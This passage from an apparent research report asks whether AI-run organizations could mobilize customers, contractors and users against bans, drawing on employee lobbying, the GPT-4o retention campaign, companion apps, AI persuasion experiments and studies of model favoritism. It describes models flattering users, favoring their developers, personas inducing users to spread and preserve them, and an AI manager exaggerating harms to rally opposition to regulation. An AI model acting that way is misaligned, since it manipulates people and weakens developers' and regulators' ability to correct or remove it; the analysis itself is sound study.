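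Better evidence comes from a survey of 101 senior aides in Congress, which Hertel-Fernandez and two colleagues ran in the autumn of 2016. They asked each aide to imagine that the office had received letters about a bill. They randomly varied the number of letters (2, 20 or 200), whether the letters supported or opposed the bill, whether the wording was similar or different, and whether the writers were employees of a large local company, ordinary constituents or members of a non-profit citizens' group.

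Of the aides who read about employees, 62% thought the letters at least somewhat representative of opinion in the district or state, compared with 34% of those who read about constituents and 29% of those who read about the citizens' group. The groups were small, from 17 to 36 aides, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Where unemployment was below average, aides treated employees' letters much like the others. Where it was above average, 72% thought employees' letters representative, against 22% for the other letters. That gap amounts to about thirteen aides against four, but Lindblom's argument would predict it, because an aide in a district short of work reads an employee's letter partly as a warning of layoffs.

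Two of the results suggest that an organization with few employees could still have some influence. Twenty letters from employees counted for as much as 200, so even a small local staff might get a hearing, although the experiment described a large company. About half of the aides found help from business with research and drafting laws very or extremely useful, against 30% for letters from employees. An AI-run organization might do this work very well with no staff at all. Both conclusions are inferences.

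In 2013 Alaska's legislature cut taxes on oil producers after an employer-backed campaign produced 12,400 letters, more than 200 for each legislator. Opponents forced a referendum on repeal in 2014. The oil companies and their allies spent more than $14 million, 28 times as much as the other side. Some companies also told workers in staff meetings that repeal could bring layoffs. Alaskans kept the tax cut with 52.7% of the vote.

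Repeal of the tax cut did worse in districts where more people worked in oil, gas and mining, even after Hertel-Fernandez allowed for how each district had voted in the 2012 presidential election. Oil workers might have voted that way without prompting, so he looked for evidence that the employers' campaign had an effect. Employers had urged staff to vote early or by absentee ballot. Support for the tax cut differed between early or absentee voters and the rest by 0.4 percentage points in the districts with the fewest workers in these industries, and by 4.7 points in the districts with the most. The pattern fits his explanation, but workers on long shifts at remote oilfields may need to vote early anyway. An AI-run producer could have bought the same advertisements, but it would have had no employees to call into meetings.

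Employees can also be a political burden. A quarter of the workers whom managers had contacted disagreed with the messages. Unions rarely coordinate their political work with employers, though a railway manager told Hertel-Fernandez that his company and its union cooperated on anything that threatened the industry. An AI-run organization would avoid internal dissent, but unions at its competitors would have a strong reason to oppose a business that replaced managers and staff with software. This is also an inference, but hotel unions fought Airbnb in New York for a similar reason.

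### Data centers

Data centers are a useful test because they bring a great deal of capital and few permanent jobs. Construction can employ a thousand people or more, but a large site typically needs only a few dozen to a few hundred once it is running. The projects that opponents disrupted in early 2026 were worth an average of about $1.7 billion each. A project of that size with 150 permanent staff would provide fewer than 90 jobs per billion dollars. In Brandenburg, Tesla planned 2,400 jobs per billion euros for its car plant and 400 for its battery plant.

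Investment on this scale did not win over people living nearby. According to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American data center projects, worth about $130 billion, from January to March. The total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later. State legislators filed more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of 2026. Members of both parties proposed statewide moratoriums, in 14 states altogether, and Maine came within one House vote of passing one.

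The dollar totals combine projects that opponents blocked with projects they only delayed. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, an earlier two-year count, lists $18 billion in blocked projects and $46 billion in delayed ones. Many of the delayed projects may still go ahead.

In an Ipsos survey from late 2025, nearly half of Americans did not want a new data center, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion have been successfully blocked*. The small number of jobs is only part of the reason. Opponents also complain about higher electricity bills, the water used for cooling, noise, falling property values and the loss of green space. One resident quoted by Fortune objected that the utility's customers, not the developer, pay when the grid needs improving. A site with ten times as many jobs might still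 have met much of this opposition. The Tesla plant was built despite complaints about water, but German planning law and Tesla's prestige played a part as well as its jobs.

An organization with few employees can still win support through the taxes it pays. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the largest concentrations of data centers in the world, has used their taxes to hold down homeowners' tax rates. Even so, in 2025 its supervisors ended a rule that let developers build data centers in some areas without the board's approval. An AI-run organization could pay taxes like any other, but a town that valued it only for the revenue would be just as happy with a human-run business that paid the same amount.

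Data centers differ from an AI-run shop or delivery service in two ways. Their users are scattered across the country, so neighbors bear the burdens without feeling that they would lose anything if the project failed. And most fights over data centers are about proposed buildings, so stopping one takes nothing away from anyone who already relies on it. These fights are therefore good evidence that money alone does not win local support, but weak evidence about whether officials would close a service with local customers.

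### Who could stand in for employees

Contractors whom the organization pays by the task, such as couriers, cleaners and repairers, are the closest substitute for employees. A shutdown would stop their income from the organization at once, and many would have no unemployment insurance. How hard they would fight it depends on how quickly they could find the same work elsewhere. Many Uber drivers also drive for Lyft, for example, so they would keep some income if one app shut down. If officials banned only AI management, a human-run rival might take over both the customers and the contractors. Like an employer, the organization would have influence over its contractors because it would decide who got the next job. Those who feared losing work might write to officials when it asked them to, as anxious employees do.

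Suppliers and merchants could be more valuable than contractors because they have employees of their own. A manager at a manufacturing company told Hertel-Fernandez that it had staff and direct suppliers in 41 states and could call on those in particular lawmakers' constituencies. In 2015 the company called on its own staff to defend the Export-Import Bank, a federal agency that helps foreign buyers pay for American goods. Congress renewed the bank that year, and the manager thought the staff's letters had swayed some wavering Republicans. An AI-run wholesaler could ask its suppliers to enlist their employees in the same way. If they lost the wholesaler, a food producer that sold it 5% of its output would probably find another buyer, while one that sold it 60% might have to lay people off, and its workers could truthfully tell a legislator so. Merchants who sold through the organization's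 website could move to a rival site, but they might lose their customer reviews and search ranking.

Shareholders would lose money in a shutdown and could not avoid the loss by moving to a rival, since the share price would fall before most of them could sell. But they usually live in many places and own other shares, so few would vote on this issue alone. Officials also expect shareholders to defend their investments and may discount what they say. Delaware's proposed AI company has a single member, so it would have many shareholders behind it only if that member were itself a company with many shareholders.

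An organization could also give people money or free services. Someone who received a monthly payment would lose all of it in a shutdown, and a competitor would be unlikely to replace it. Recipients might therefore be loyal, but a payment large enough to change many votes would be expensive, and critics would say that the organization was buying support. Free services cost less, but users can often switch to another free service. People may also not vote to protect a payment. Alaska pays residents a yearly dividend out of its oil wealth, and supporters of higher oil taxes there argued that Alaskans were giving up their share. They still lost, though they were also badly outspent.

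### Can customers do the work alone?

Uber's drivers and Airbnb's hosts were good advocates because they had income at stake and lived where the rules applied. A driver who tells a committee that she pays her rent with money from the app is harder to dismiss than a passenger who would have to wait longer for a taxi. Drivers could also answer the charge that the company was a rich outsider, since they were neither rich nor outsiders. But even with the support of drivers and riders, ridesharing companies lost many local fights. Wen and colleagues report that 64 American cities passed 130 local bans on ridesharing between 2009 and 2019, and the companies responded by asking state legislatures to overrule the cities.

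Users have sometimes helped an organization win a political fight even when it had few employees. In January 2012 Wikipedia, whose parent foundation had about a hundred employees, closed its English-language site for a day to protest two copyright bills and directed readers to their representatives in Congress. Google and Tumblr also urged their users to write. Congressional leaders shelved both bills within two days. But nobody was proposing to ban Wikipedia, and companies with far more employees opposed the same bills. Wikipedia also had thousands of volunteer editors, whose discussion led to the closure. An AI-run encyclopedia might have as many readers but no such community to speak for it.

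The kratom users, who believed that nothing could replace what they would lose, are a better match for Uber's drivers. Customers of an AI-run medical or care service might feel the same way, though customers of an AI-run grocer probably would not, because there is another shop nearby. In the votes-at-stake formula, then, customers can replace employees only where r is low and a is high.

Customers may also ask for rules that a company opposes, as the ridesharing petitions suggested. In a 2016 survey that Wen and colleagues cite, 76% of ridesharing users thought that insurance, driver registration and vehicle identification plates were essential to public safety. Employees whose jobs depend on the company have more reason than customers to accept its view of such rules.

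### Would people trust an AI manager?

If an organization had to rely on customers instead of employees to defend it politically, it would help if they liked its management. No pollster appears to have asked a representative sample whether they would trust or favour a company run by an AI system. The closest question is from December 2022, when the Pew Research Center asked Americans about employers letting AI make final hiring decisions, and 71% were opposed and 7% were in favour. Those answers are almost four years old, and many people have used AI a great deal since then. Respondents could also imagine being the rejected applicant, whereas a customer who never applies for a job at the company might care only about its prices.

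## Do people organize to defend AI systems they rely on?

Some people have campaigned to keep an AI system. When OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, withdrew its GPT-4o model, users signed petitions, cancelled subscriptions, wrote to investors and stood outside the company's headquarters. They won a reprieve of about six months. But they were campaigning against OpenAI, and no government had tried to take the model from them.

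### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for the next fifteen months. Many users liked its warm, relaxed way of talking. An update in April 2025 made it praise almost anything users told it, including plainly dangerous decisions, and OpenAI reversed the update within days.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed its predecessor, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT without notice. Users flooded Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with requests to bring it back during an online question-and-answer session. He restored it for paying subscribers within five days, according to Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026). He promised only to see how many people used it before deciding how long to keep it.

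In late September users noticed that ChatGPT switched to another model when a conversation turned emotional, even if they had chosen GPT-4o. They started a new petition. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the switching was a safety measure, and OpenAI kept it.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had brought the model back after an earlier removal because some subscribers needed time to move their work and preferred its style. It said it had since made newer models warmer and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. A petition that a user had started in April 2025, before the first removal, passed 20,000 names. National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* reports that some users in China, where ChatGPT is blocked and people need special software to use it, wrote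 to OpenAI's investors, including Microsoft and SoftBank. OpenAI still retired the model, and three days later La Opinión's *Adiós a ChatGPT 4o* (2026) put the petition above 21,000 names.

The campaigners then asked for less. One petition, begun just before the retirement, asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) so that volunteers could preserve it. On 28 February more than thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters with several hundred paper cranes. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights organization asked for the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least a promise never to delete them. On 7 October a longtime supporter proposed that OpenAI adopt an archive policy for all its retired models.

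The fullest account of the efforts to save GPT-4o is a Chinese-language article from IT之家, *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续*. In October 2026, the original petition had 23,930 names and the petition for the model's weights had 472. OpenAI had not replied to the requests.

Developers could still access GPT-4o through the API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. OpenAI planned to withdraw the oldest API version on 23 October. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that the remaining versions will follow on 14 January 2027.

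Other users have since copied the campaign. On 10 November 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire ChatGPT's Standard Voice Mode a month later. The petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) asks the company to keep it, partly for people who depend on it for accessibility.

### How large the movement was

Clubic calculated that 0.1% of ChatGPT's 800 million users is 800,000 people. That is probably too high, because the 800 million are weekly users and OpenAI's percentage is a daily figure. But the petition for the weights called the percentage misleading. ChatGPT kept moving people to GPT-5 automatically, and free users could not choose GPT-4o at all. The share must have been higher than 0.1% among subscribers who could choose it.

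Even if there were 800,000 users, the main petition's signatures equaled about 3% of that number. If all the signers had been Americans spread evenly across House districts, each district would have had about 55. The successful kratom campaign had only about 230 petition signatures per district, but its supporters also called their representatives, while the GPT-4o campaigners mostly addressed a company.

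Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages, an average of about ten posts per account. The campaign succeeded in August and failed in February, but posting peaked around the February retirement, so the volume of protest does not explain the results.

OpenAI's explanation is that most subscribers had moved to newer models by February, so less was at stake. This is plausible, but the company also had a reason to want GPT-4o gone. Several families had sued OpenAI, alleging that the model had manipulated users emotionally over long conversations or discussed suicide with people who later died. An OpenAI employee had written on X that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon.

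About 48% of the posts that Wu could interpret made a demand. Of those, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% wanted access to GPT-4o, and 3.5% wanted long-term preservation or a copy to run independently. Wu had no category for appeals to lawmakers. Such appeals were probably rare, since Wu built the categories from what recurred in the posts, but some may have been counted under users' rights or other demands. The numbers are provisional because a language model, GPT-4o mini, coded the posts, and Wu has not yet finished checking how reliably it sorted the demands.

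Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied the first wave more closely. Two researchers read all 1,482 English posts in the sample, which came from 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 13% of the posts described dependence on GPT-4o for work, about 27% described an emotional bond with it, and 6.3% described both. Well over half fitted none of the researchers' categories. One user with a companion called Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

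Lai also looked at what turned complaints into claims about rights. Of the 31 posts that described the change in words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 (about half) also spoke of rights, consent or choice, compared with about 15% of the other posts. The data cannot show that one caused the other, but the pattern matches a well-known finding in psychology that people resist more strongly when someone openly restricts their freedom. If customers of an AI-run organization behaved the same way, a sudden ban would provoke more protest than a rule with a long transition, though this is an inference from a few dozen posts.

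Both studies cover only people who used the hashtag. Lai warns that these users may not represent the much larger number who lost GPT-4o and posted nothing.

### Defending a model or defending an organization

The GPT-4o campaign shows that people can become attached to an AI product, but not that they would defend an organization against the law. These users were angry with OpenAI, and questions of trust in the company and its response were the most common theme in Wu's sample.

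A ban on an AI-run organization would put the organization and its customers on the same side, which should make a campaign against the ban easier. The organization could supply money, contact lists and ready-made messages, as Uber did. But the GPT-4o users were attached to how a particular model talked to them. Customers of an AI-run organization would probably become attached to the AI managing it only if they talked to that AI themselves, though this is an inference.

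The campaign also affected a developer's control over its own model, without any law being involved. OpenAI had the legal right and technical means to remove GPT-4o in August 2025, but user pressure delayed the removal until February 2026. The 2026 paper *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that users can become attached to a model built for emotional attunement and oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment itself a safety concern. The six-month delay supports the warning, although OpenAI chose to delay and could have removed the model at any time.

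### Replika and Soulmate

Companion apps, whose users create a chatbot friend or partner, offer a harder test because they sell attachment. Replika, the best-known, had 2 million users in early 2023, including 250,000 paying subscribers, according to company figures in Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023). Subscribers could make the companion a romantic partner for $69.99 a year.

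In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, objecting that the app gave children unsuitable replies and did not check ages. The company faced a fine of up to $21.5 million if it did not comply within 20 days. Vice reported that shortly afterwards users found their AI companions had begun to refuse erotic role play.

OECD's *Replika AI Chatbot's Removal of Sexual Features Causes Emotional Harm to Users* (2023) records distress, a backlash and petitions, and attributes the removal partly to regulatory concerns. In March, Replika's developer restored the features only for people who had signed up before February.

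*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that the removal made customers feel that their companion's identity had ended, and that those who felt this were more likely to mourn. In an earlier case study, summarized by Lai, some users compared the change to a death and felt betrayed by the company, although a regulator had helped bring the change about.

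The Italian order applied only in Italy, but the change also affected users in other countries. If the order caused the change, those users, like Airbnb's guests, couldn't vote in the place where officials had acted, but they could still pressure the company, which wanted their subscriptions.

Soulmate, another companion service, shut down. According to Lai, the communication scholar Jaime Banks found that some users spoke of the closure as a deletion, others as a departure or a death. Users who thought of their companion as an idea or a set of data tried to recreate it on another service, while those who thought it existed only inside Soulmate, and so could not be moved, grieved for it.

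In the votes-at-stake formula, recreating a companion elsewhere raises r, the share of users who can replace the service, so attachment alone does not make a service irreplaceable. GPT-4o users were similarly divided. Lai found few who talked of moving to another service, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported on people who were making their own substitutes. After Soulmate closed, its users also had no company left to collect signatures, send messages or pay for advertisements, and customers of an AI-run organization that had already shut down would have the same difficulty.

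### How common is dependence?

In the largest measurement, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Claude is the chatbot of the AI company Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. One AI model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales, including emotional attachment and reliance.

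About 1 in 1,200 conversations showed severe attachment, meaning that the user's sense of identity had become tied to the AI, and about 1 in 2,500 showed severe reliance, meaning that the user could not function without it, according to The Decoder's account of the results. At those rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 83,000 with severe attachment and 40,000 with severe reliance. Moderate cases are more common. The study analysed 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance, which is about 1 in 390 if the sample contained no other such conversations.

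These figures count conversations, but a political estimate needs the number of dependent people. That number could be much smaller, because someone who consults a chatbot all day may account for dozens of severe conversations. It could also be larger, because some dependence would show only over months and the graders saw one conversation at a time. The grading is also imprecise. More than 95% of the model's grades were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale, but that includes cases where one grade was "moderate" and the other "severe".

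Sharma and colleagues also found that conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions received more thumbs-up ratings than average. An AI-run organization that adjusted its service to customer ratings might therefore make customers more dependent without anyone intending it. This is an inference from chat ratings, and Sharma and colleagues note that some people may like to defer.

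In 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a four-week trial that randomly assigned 981 participants to a text or voice chatbot and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. Participants who used the chatbot more each day ended the trial lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialized less with other people. But participants chose how long to use it each day, so the trial does not show that heavy use caused the dependence. People who were already becoming lonelier may have turned to the chatbot more.

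In a 12-week study of 25 Replika users, summarized by Wu, attachment usually grew gradually through repeated conversation. In *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality*, Bhat surveyed 344 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and identified patterns of addictive use. The survey was anonymous and had no comparison group, so it cannot show how common such use is.

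None of these studies asked whether participants would write to a legislator or change their vote if they lost the service. They describe how much people might miss it, but the political response is still a guess.

### Attachment, skill and business reliance

Emotional attachment appears to affect a small share of users very strongly. The people in Lai's sample wrote of panic and grief, and would be the most likely to act if officials threatened a service. In the formula, a could be high among them, and r could be low for those who see the companion as tied to one system. But N is small, and they are spread across many electoral districts and countries. A companion service run by an AI system might still gather enough of them to put pressure on a regulator.

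More people depend on AI for work. Some users in Lai's sample had spent months learning to get good results from GPT-4o and had built their businesses around it. One described losing it without notice as "a huge blow to business". Most people in this position can switch, though, because several companies offer comparable tools. They lose time learning how another model behaves, and some may lose income.

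People who rely on AI can also lose skills without noticing. A 2025 study of four Polish endoscopy centres found that after doctors became used to AI assistance, they detected precancerous growths in about 22% of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from about 28% before. The study compared periods before and after the centres introduced AI and was not a randomized trial, so other changes may have contributed. Doctors who lose skill in this way come to need some AI system, but not a particular supplier. They might oppose a law that took away all such tools, but would have much less reason to oppose the closure of one AI-run company that sold them.

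Many businesses rely on AI, often without knowing which model they use. Digital Matters advised website owners to check their plugins, because an add-on that writes text for a site may run on GPT-4o mini, one of the models due for removal from the API in January. A shop owner who has never heard of GPT-4o mini will not campaign to keep it. The plugin's maker can usually switch to another model and test the results, and the owner may not notice the change.

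A firm finds it harder to switch suppliers when its current one handles more of its business, such as customer records, order history and payments. If an AI-run organization handled all of these for a few thousand small firms, its sudden closure could stop them trading for days or weeks. Because these firms have employees, a few thousand of them might have more political weight than a much larger number of users attached to a chatbot. This is an inference, and it would be weaker if the firms could export their records to a competitor.

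### When a government order removed a model

Anthropic released the AI model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the United States government ordered the company, on national-security grounds, to deny access to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelistest eemal hoida* (2026) reports that the order also covered Mythos 5, a less restricted version. Anthropic could not check the nationality of millions of users at once, so it switched both models off for everyone.

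The company complied but publicly argued that the government had relied on a narrow way of bypassing the model's safeguards, which did not justify recalling a commercial product. *Why Was 'Fable 5' Banned?* (Pygas, 2026) describes users asking within days why the model had gone. Subscribers began to regain access on 1 July, after Anthropic had added new cybersecurity safeguards and agreed to work more closely with officials on testing future models. Users' protests play no part in Happy Mag's account of the episode, *Anthropic's most powerful AI is back after an 18-day shutdown*.

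The episode is a poor test of loyalty because customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, and new sessions ran on the company's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, so almost everyone had an immediate substitute. If the order had removed a model that people had relied on for two years, and nothing similar had been available, the reaction might have resembled the GPT-4o campaign, but directed at officials.

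### Users and lawmakers

Legislators gave users of companion chatbots a reason to organize in 2026. The GUARD Act, a bill in Congress, would bar people under 18 from AI companions. According to Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids*, it would also require every chatbot user to have an account and prove their age, and would freeze existing accounts until their owners did so. Adults could therefore lose access temporarily. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 on 30 April. Critics include the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, which raised concerns about privacy and free expression, according to *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots* (2026) in the conservative Western Journal.

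The opponents that reporters noticed in state legislatures were also organizations. At a Wisconsin hearing in February on limiting minors' access to humanlike chatbots, the objections came from a coalition of technology companies, the industry group Chamber of Progress and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Wisconsin Bill Would Put Guardrails On Teen Use Of Humanlike AI Chatbots* (2026). An Oregon bill on AI companions passed the state Senate, and nobody had formally filed testimony against it by 24 February, according to Willamette Week's *New Guardrails for AI Companions Could Be Coming to Oregon* (2026).

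In Colorado, Elise Khong, a 15-year-old student in Denver, testified in favor of more regulation. She told legislators that classmates could move from using AI for schoolwork to relying on it emotionally. The bill she testified on would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human and forbid them to encourage emotional dependence in minors. The state House passed it 40 to 24, according to Colorado Politics' *Bipartisan Colorado bill targeting AI chatbot risks advances* (2026).

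Individual users may have written to legislators without reporters noticing, but there are reasons to expect few to speak up. Most of these bills don't restrict adults' companion chatbots, and the teenagers they do restrict cannot vote. People attached to a chatbot may also be embarrassed to say so at a public hearing. In Wu's sample, about 13% of the posts that made a demand objected to how others portrayed GPT-4o users, for example as addicted or delusional. Parents who support the bills can describe a child's death, as Megan Garcia has done since her son Sewell killed himself after talking with a chatbot.

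Companies can also influence these laws without getting their users to campaign. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reported that technology companies were trying to write state safety rules that would exempt some of their main products.

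## Could an AI-run organization recruit its own supporters?

An AI-run organization that wanted its customers to resist a ban would have to find the sympathetic ones, make its case to them, ask them to act and keep them interested until officials decided. Researchers have found large effects when testing AI systems on making a case and on asking people to act. There is much less evidence that AI can find supporters or keep them.

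### Making the case

In the experiments so far, researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays participants to take part in studies, so the AI systems did not have to find an audience. An organization with customers would already know how to reach them and which ones order every week, and it could ask them what they thought of a proposed ban. According to Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, political campaigns already use bots that sound like the candidate to hold personalized text conversations with voters. An AI manager could probably use similar conversations to sort customers by their views, though this is an inference, and some regular customers might want a human in charge.

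Two large 2025 studies linked conversations with AI to changes in political opinion. One, in *Nature*, found that they could shift voters' preferences. The other, in *Science*, found that the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants.

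In the first experiment, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. Compared with that group, the persuasive AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points. Ordinary people moved it by 4.7 points, and 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament moved it by 7.2. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved it by 8.3, although they had picked the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a later experiment, 19 professional canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points.

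AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. The AI systems wrote almost 300 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to roughly human length and speed, AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it for eight hours. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits and 12 with them. Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. An AI-run organization could therefore exaggerate how much a ban would harm its customers and expect many to believe it. This inference is based on conversations about public policy, however, and customers may be better at judging how much they need a shop.

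In the last experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with an AI system or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI system by about 21 pence.

Cost matters as much as skill. Talking to 100,000 customers for ten minutes each would cost about £2.3 million at the £140 an hour that the researchers paid canvassers. An AI system could do it for a small fraction of that, so a small organization could afford to talk to every willing customer.

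### From opinion to action

People often agree with a cause but do nothing about it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could get people to act, in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. An AI system talked with each person for about seven minutes and tried to get them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear weapons, child poverty or tree protection. To sign, participants had to open a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the campaign. The share who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher than in the control group in the first experiment and 19.7 points higher in the second.

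The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that gathered the most signatures. The researchers found no significant correlation between the two effects across 15 versions in the first experiment and eight in the second. Conversations full of facts about the issue did well at changing opinions, but they produced the smallest gain in signatures in the second experiment. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, and increased signing mainly among those who did.

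AI had its larger effect on behaviour, which suits an organization with loyal customers. It would not have to convert anybody, only get people who already liked the service to act. This is an inference, since none of the petitions defended a business.

Getting someone to write to an official is harder than getting a signature in a paid survey. Prolific participants earned about £12 an hour to read what the AI wrote, and nobody argued the other side. The AI was also not defending its own organization, which would have given people a reason to distrust it. Writing a letter takes longer than signing, and calling a commissioner's office takes some nerve. Officials may know how little effort a signature takes, which might help explain why signature counts predicted nothing in Wen and colleagues' study of ridesharing.

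Reaching people may be a larger obstacle than persuading them. Suppose an organization messages 100,000 customers, 2% of them talk with its AI system, and the conversation adds 20 percentage points to the share who sign. The campaign gains 400 signatures. If the AI became a fifth more persuasive, the gain would rise to 480. If instead 10% of customers had the conversation, it would rise to 2,000. These figures are illustrative, but Hackenburg and colleagues also suspect that exposure is the main bottleneck.

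A 2025 campaign gives a rough idea of response rates. A consultant used CiviClick, a platform for letter-writing campaigns, to oppose clean-air rules in Southern California. According to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, CiviClick's chief executive said it had contacted more than half a million people and generated more than 20,000 messages. That is about four messages per hundred people, and the real rate was lower because some of the supposed senders said they had written nothing.

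### How long persuasion lasts

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues, who had tested debaters and canvassers, went back to their participants. Of those who had discussed policy, 2,782 rated the same proposals again, most of them about ten months after the conversation. AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When the people in the donation experiment received another £1, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave.

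Whether this fading matters depends on when the official has to decide. Uber's appeal in Miami-Dade worked within days, and a letter stays on file even if its writer's opinion later changes. But if political anger fades as these opinions did, a mayor who imposes a ban ten months before an election might face only a seventh of the anger an AI campaign stirred up by election day.

An AI-run organization could try to keep its customers persuaded by talking to them repeatedly, but nobody has shown that this would work. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future research, because the effects might hold, build up or wear off. Customers of an AI-run grocer might also shop elsewhere if they got a political message every week.

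### Do chatbots favor their developers?

Customers who heard about a ban might ask a chatbot such as ChatGPT about it. If chatbots leaned towards AI companies, an AI-run organization might gain support without campaigning.

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether 21 models from seven companies favor the company that made them. They asked the models to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 forms of question, and had other AI models score how favorable each answer was. A simple average would mislead because some companies have worse scandals than others, so they tested whether each company's models were unusually gentle about their own company after allowing for differences between stories, models and questions.

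Finke and Casper found favoritism in models from four companies, but not in models from Alibaba, Google or Meta. On a scale from 0 (even-handed) to 1 (complete favoritism), the score was 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI. On the judges' five-point scale, that is roughly 0.6 of a point for xAI and 0.15 for OpenAI. At each of the four companies, the newest model showed the least favoritism. That could reflect progress, or newer models may be better at recognizing a test.

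The study can't explain why the bias exists. Developers may have trained it in deliberately, or it may come from training material that employees wrote. Finke and Casper also suggest that a model may protect its developer's reputation to protect itself. Only this last explanation would suggest that an AI manager might campaign for its organization without instructions, and there is no evidence for it yet.

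Other tests have had mixed results. In *Value Leakage* (2026), tagging OpenAI in the post under discussion did not change GPT-5.4's and GPT-5.5's estimates of the chance that language models would lead to human-level AI by 2035. *Relative Bias* (2025) found that Meta's public chatbot answered questions about Meta differently from other companies' models, while the open version of the underlying model, Llama 4, did not. All three Meta models that Finke and Casper tested were open, so their result for Meta may not hold for its public chatbot, to which the company can add instructions and filters. *Relative Bias* compared only how similar the answers were, so it does not show whether the chatbot favored Meta.

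No study appears to have measured whether chatbots oppose AI regulation when users ask about it. The nearest evidence is a single answer that Finke and Casper quote. They asked a DeepSeek model to take a position on whether an allegation against DeepSeek was a reason to regulate the company more, and it said no. But they picked that example because it was the most favorable of its kind, so it can't show how common such answers are.

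Even a strong bias would help the developer more than the organization. A shop running on a rented model would benefit only where its interests matched the developer's, for instance in opposing a ban on all AI management. The developer could also refuse to let its model campaign for the shop. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies supplying persuasive AI could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

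### Personas that attract followers

Some chatbot users have promoted an AI character without any company asking them to. Adele Lopez's online essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* describes chatbot personas that encouraged their users to spread them. Many of the personas wrote about spirals, and other writers now call them Spiral Personas. According to CivAI's summary of the phenomenon, *Parasitic AI*, the user took up a larger project in about 30% of cases. Some started forums or websites, and some published manifestos. Others saved a description of the persona so that they could recreate it in another model, such as Claude instead of GPT-4o. Some of these users also called for AI rights.

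This evidence is weak. Lopez wrote that the picture was still unclear and that many cases were fairly harmless. She worked from cases she could find, and people who talk publicly about their chatbot are easier to find than people who lose interest after a week. The 30% therefore applies only to her collection, and the share among chatbot users in general must be far smaller. It is also hard to tell whether the user or the chatbot was leading. A user who liked mystical writing may have drawn it out of the chatbot, which then produced more. Readers disputed whether the users held false beliefs and whether they came to harm. A later essay, *Persona Parasitology*, called the discussion so far "fairly descriptive" and asked what the idea of a parasite would predict.

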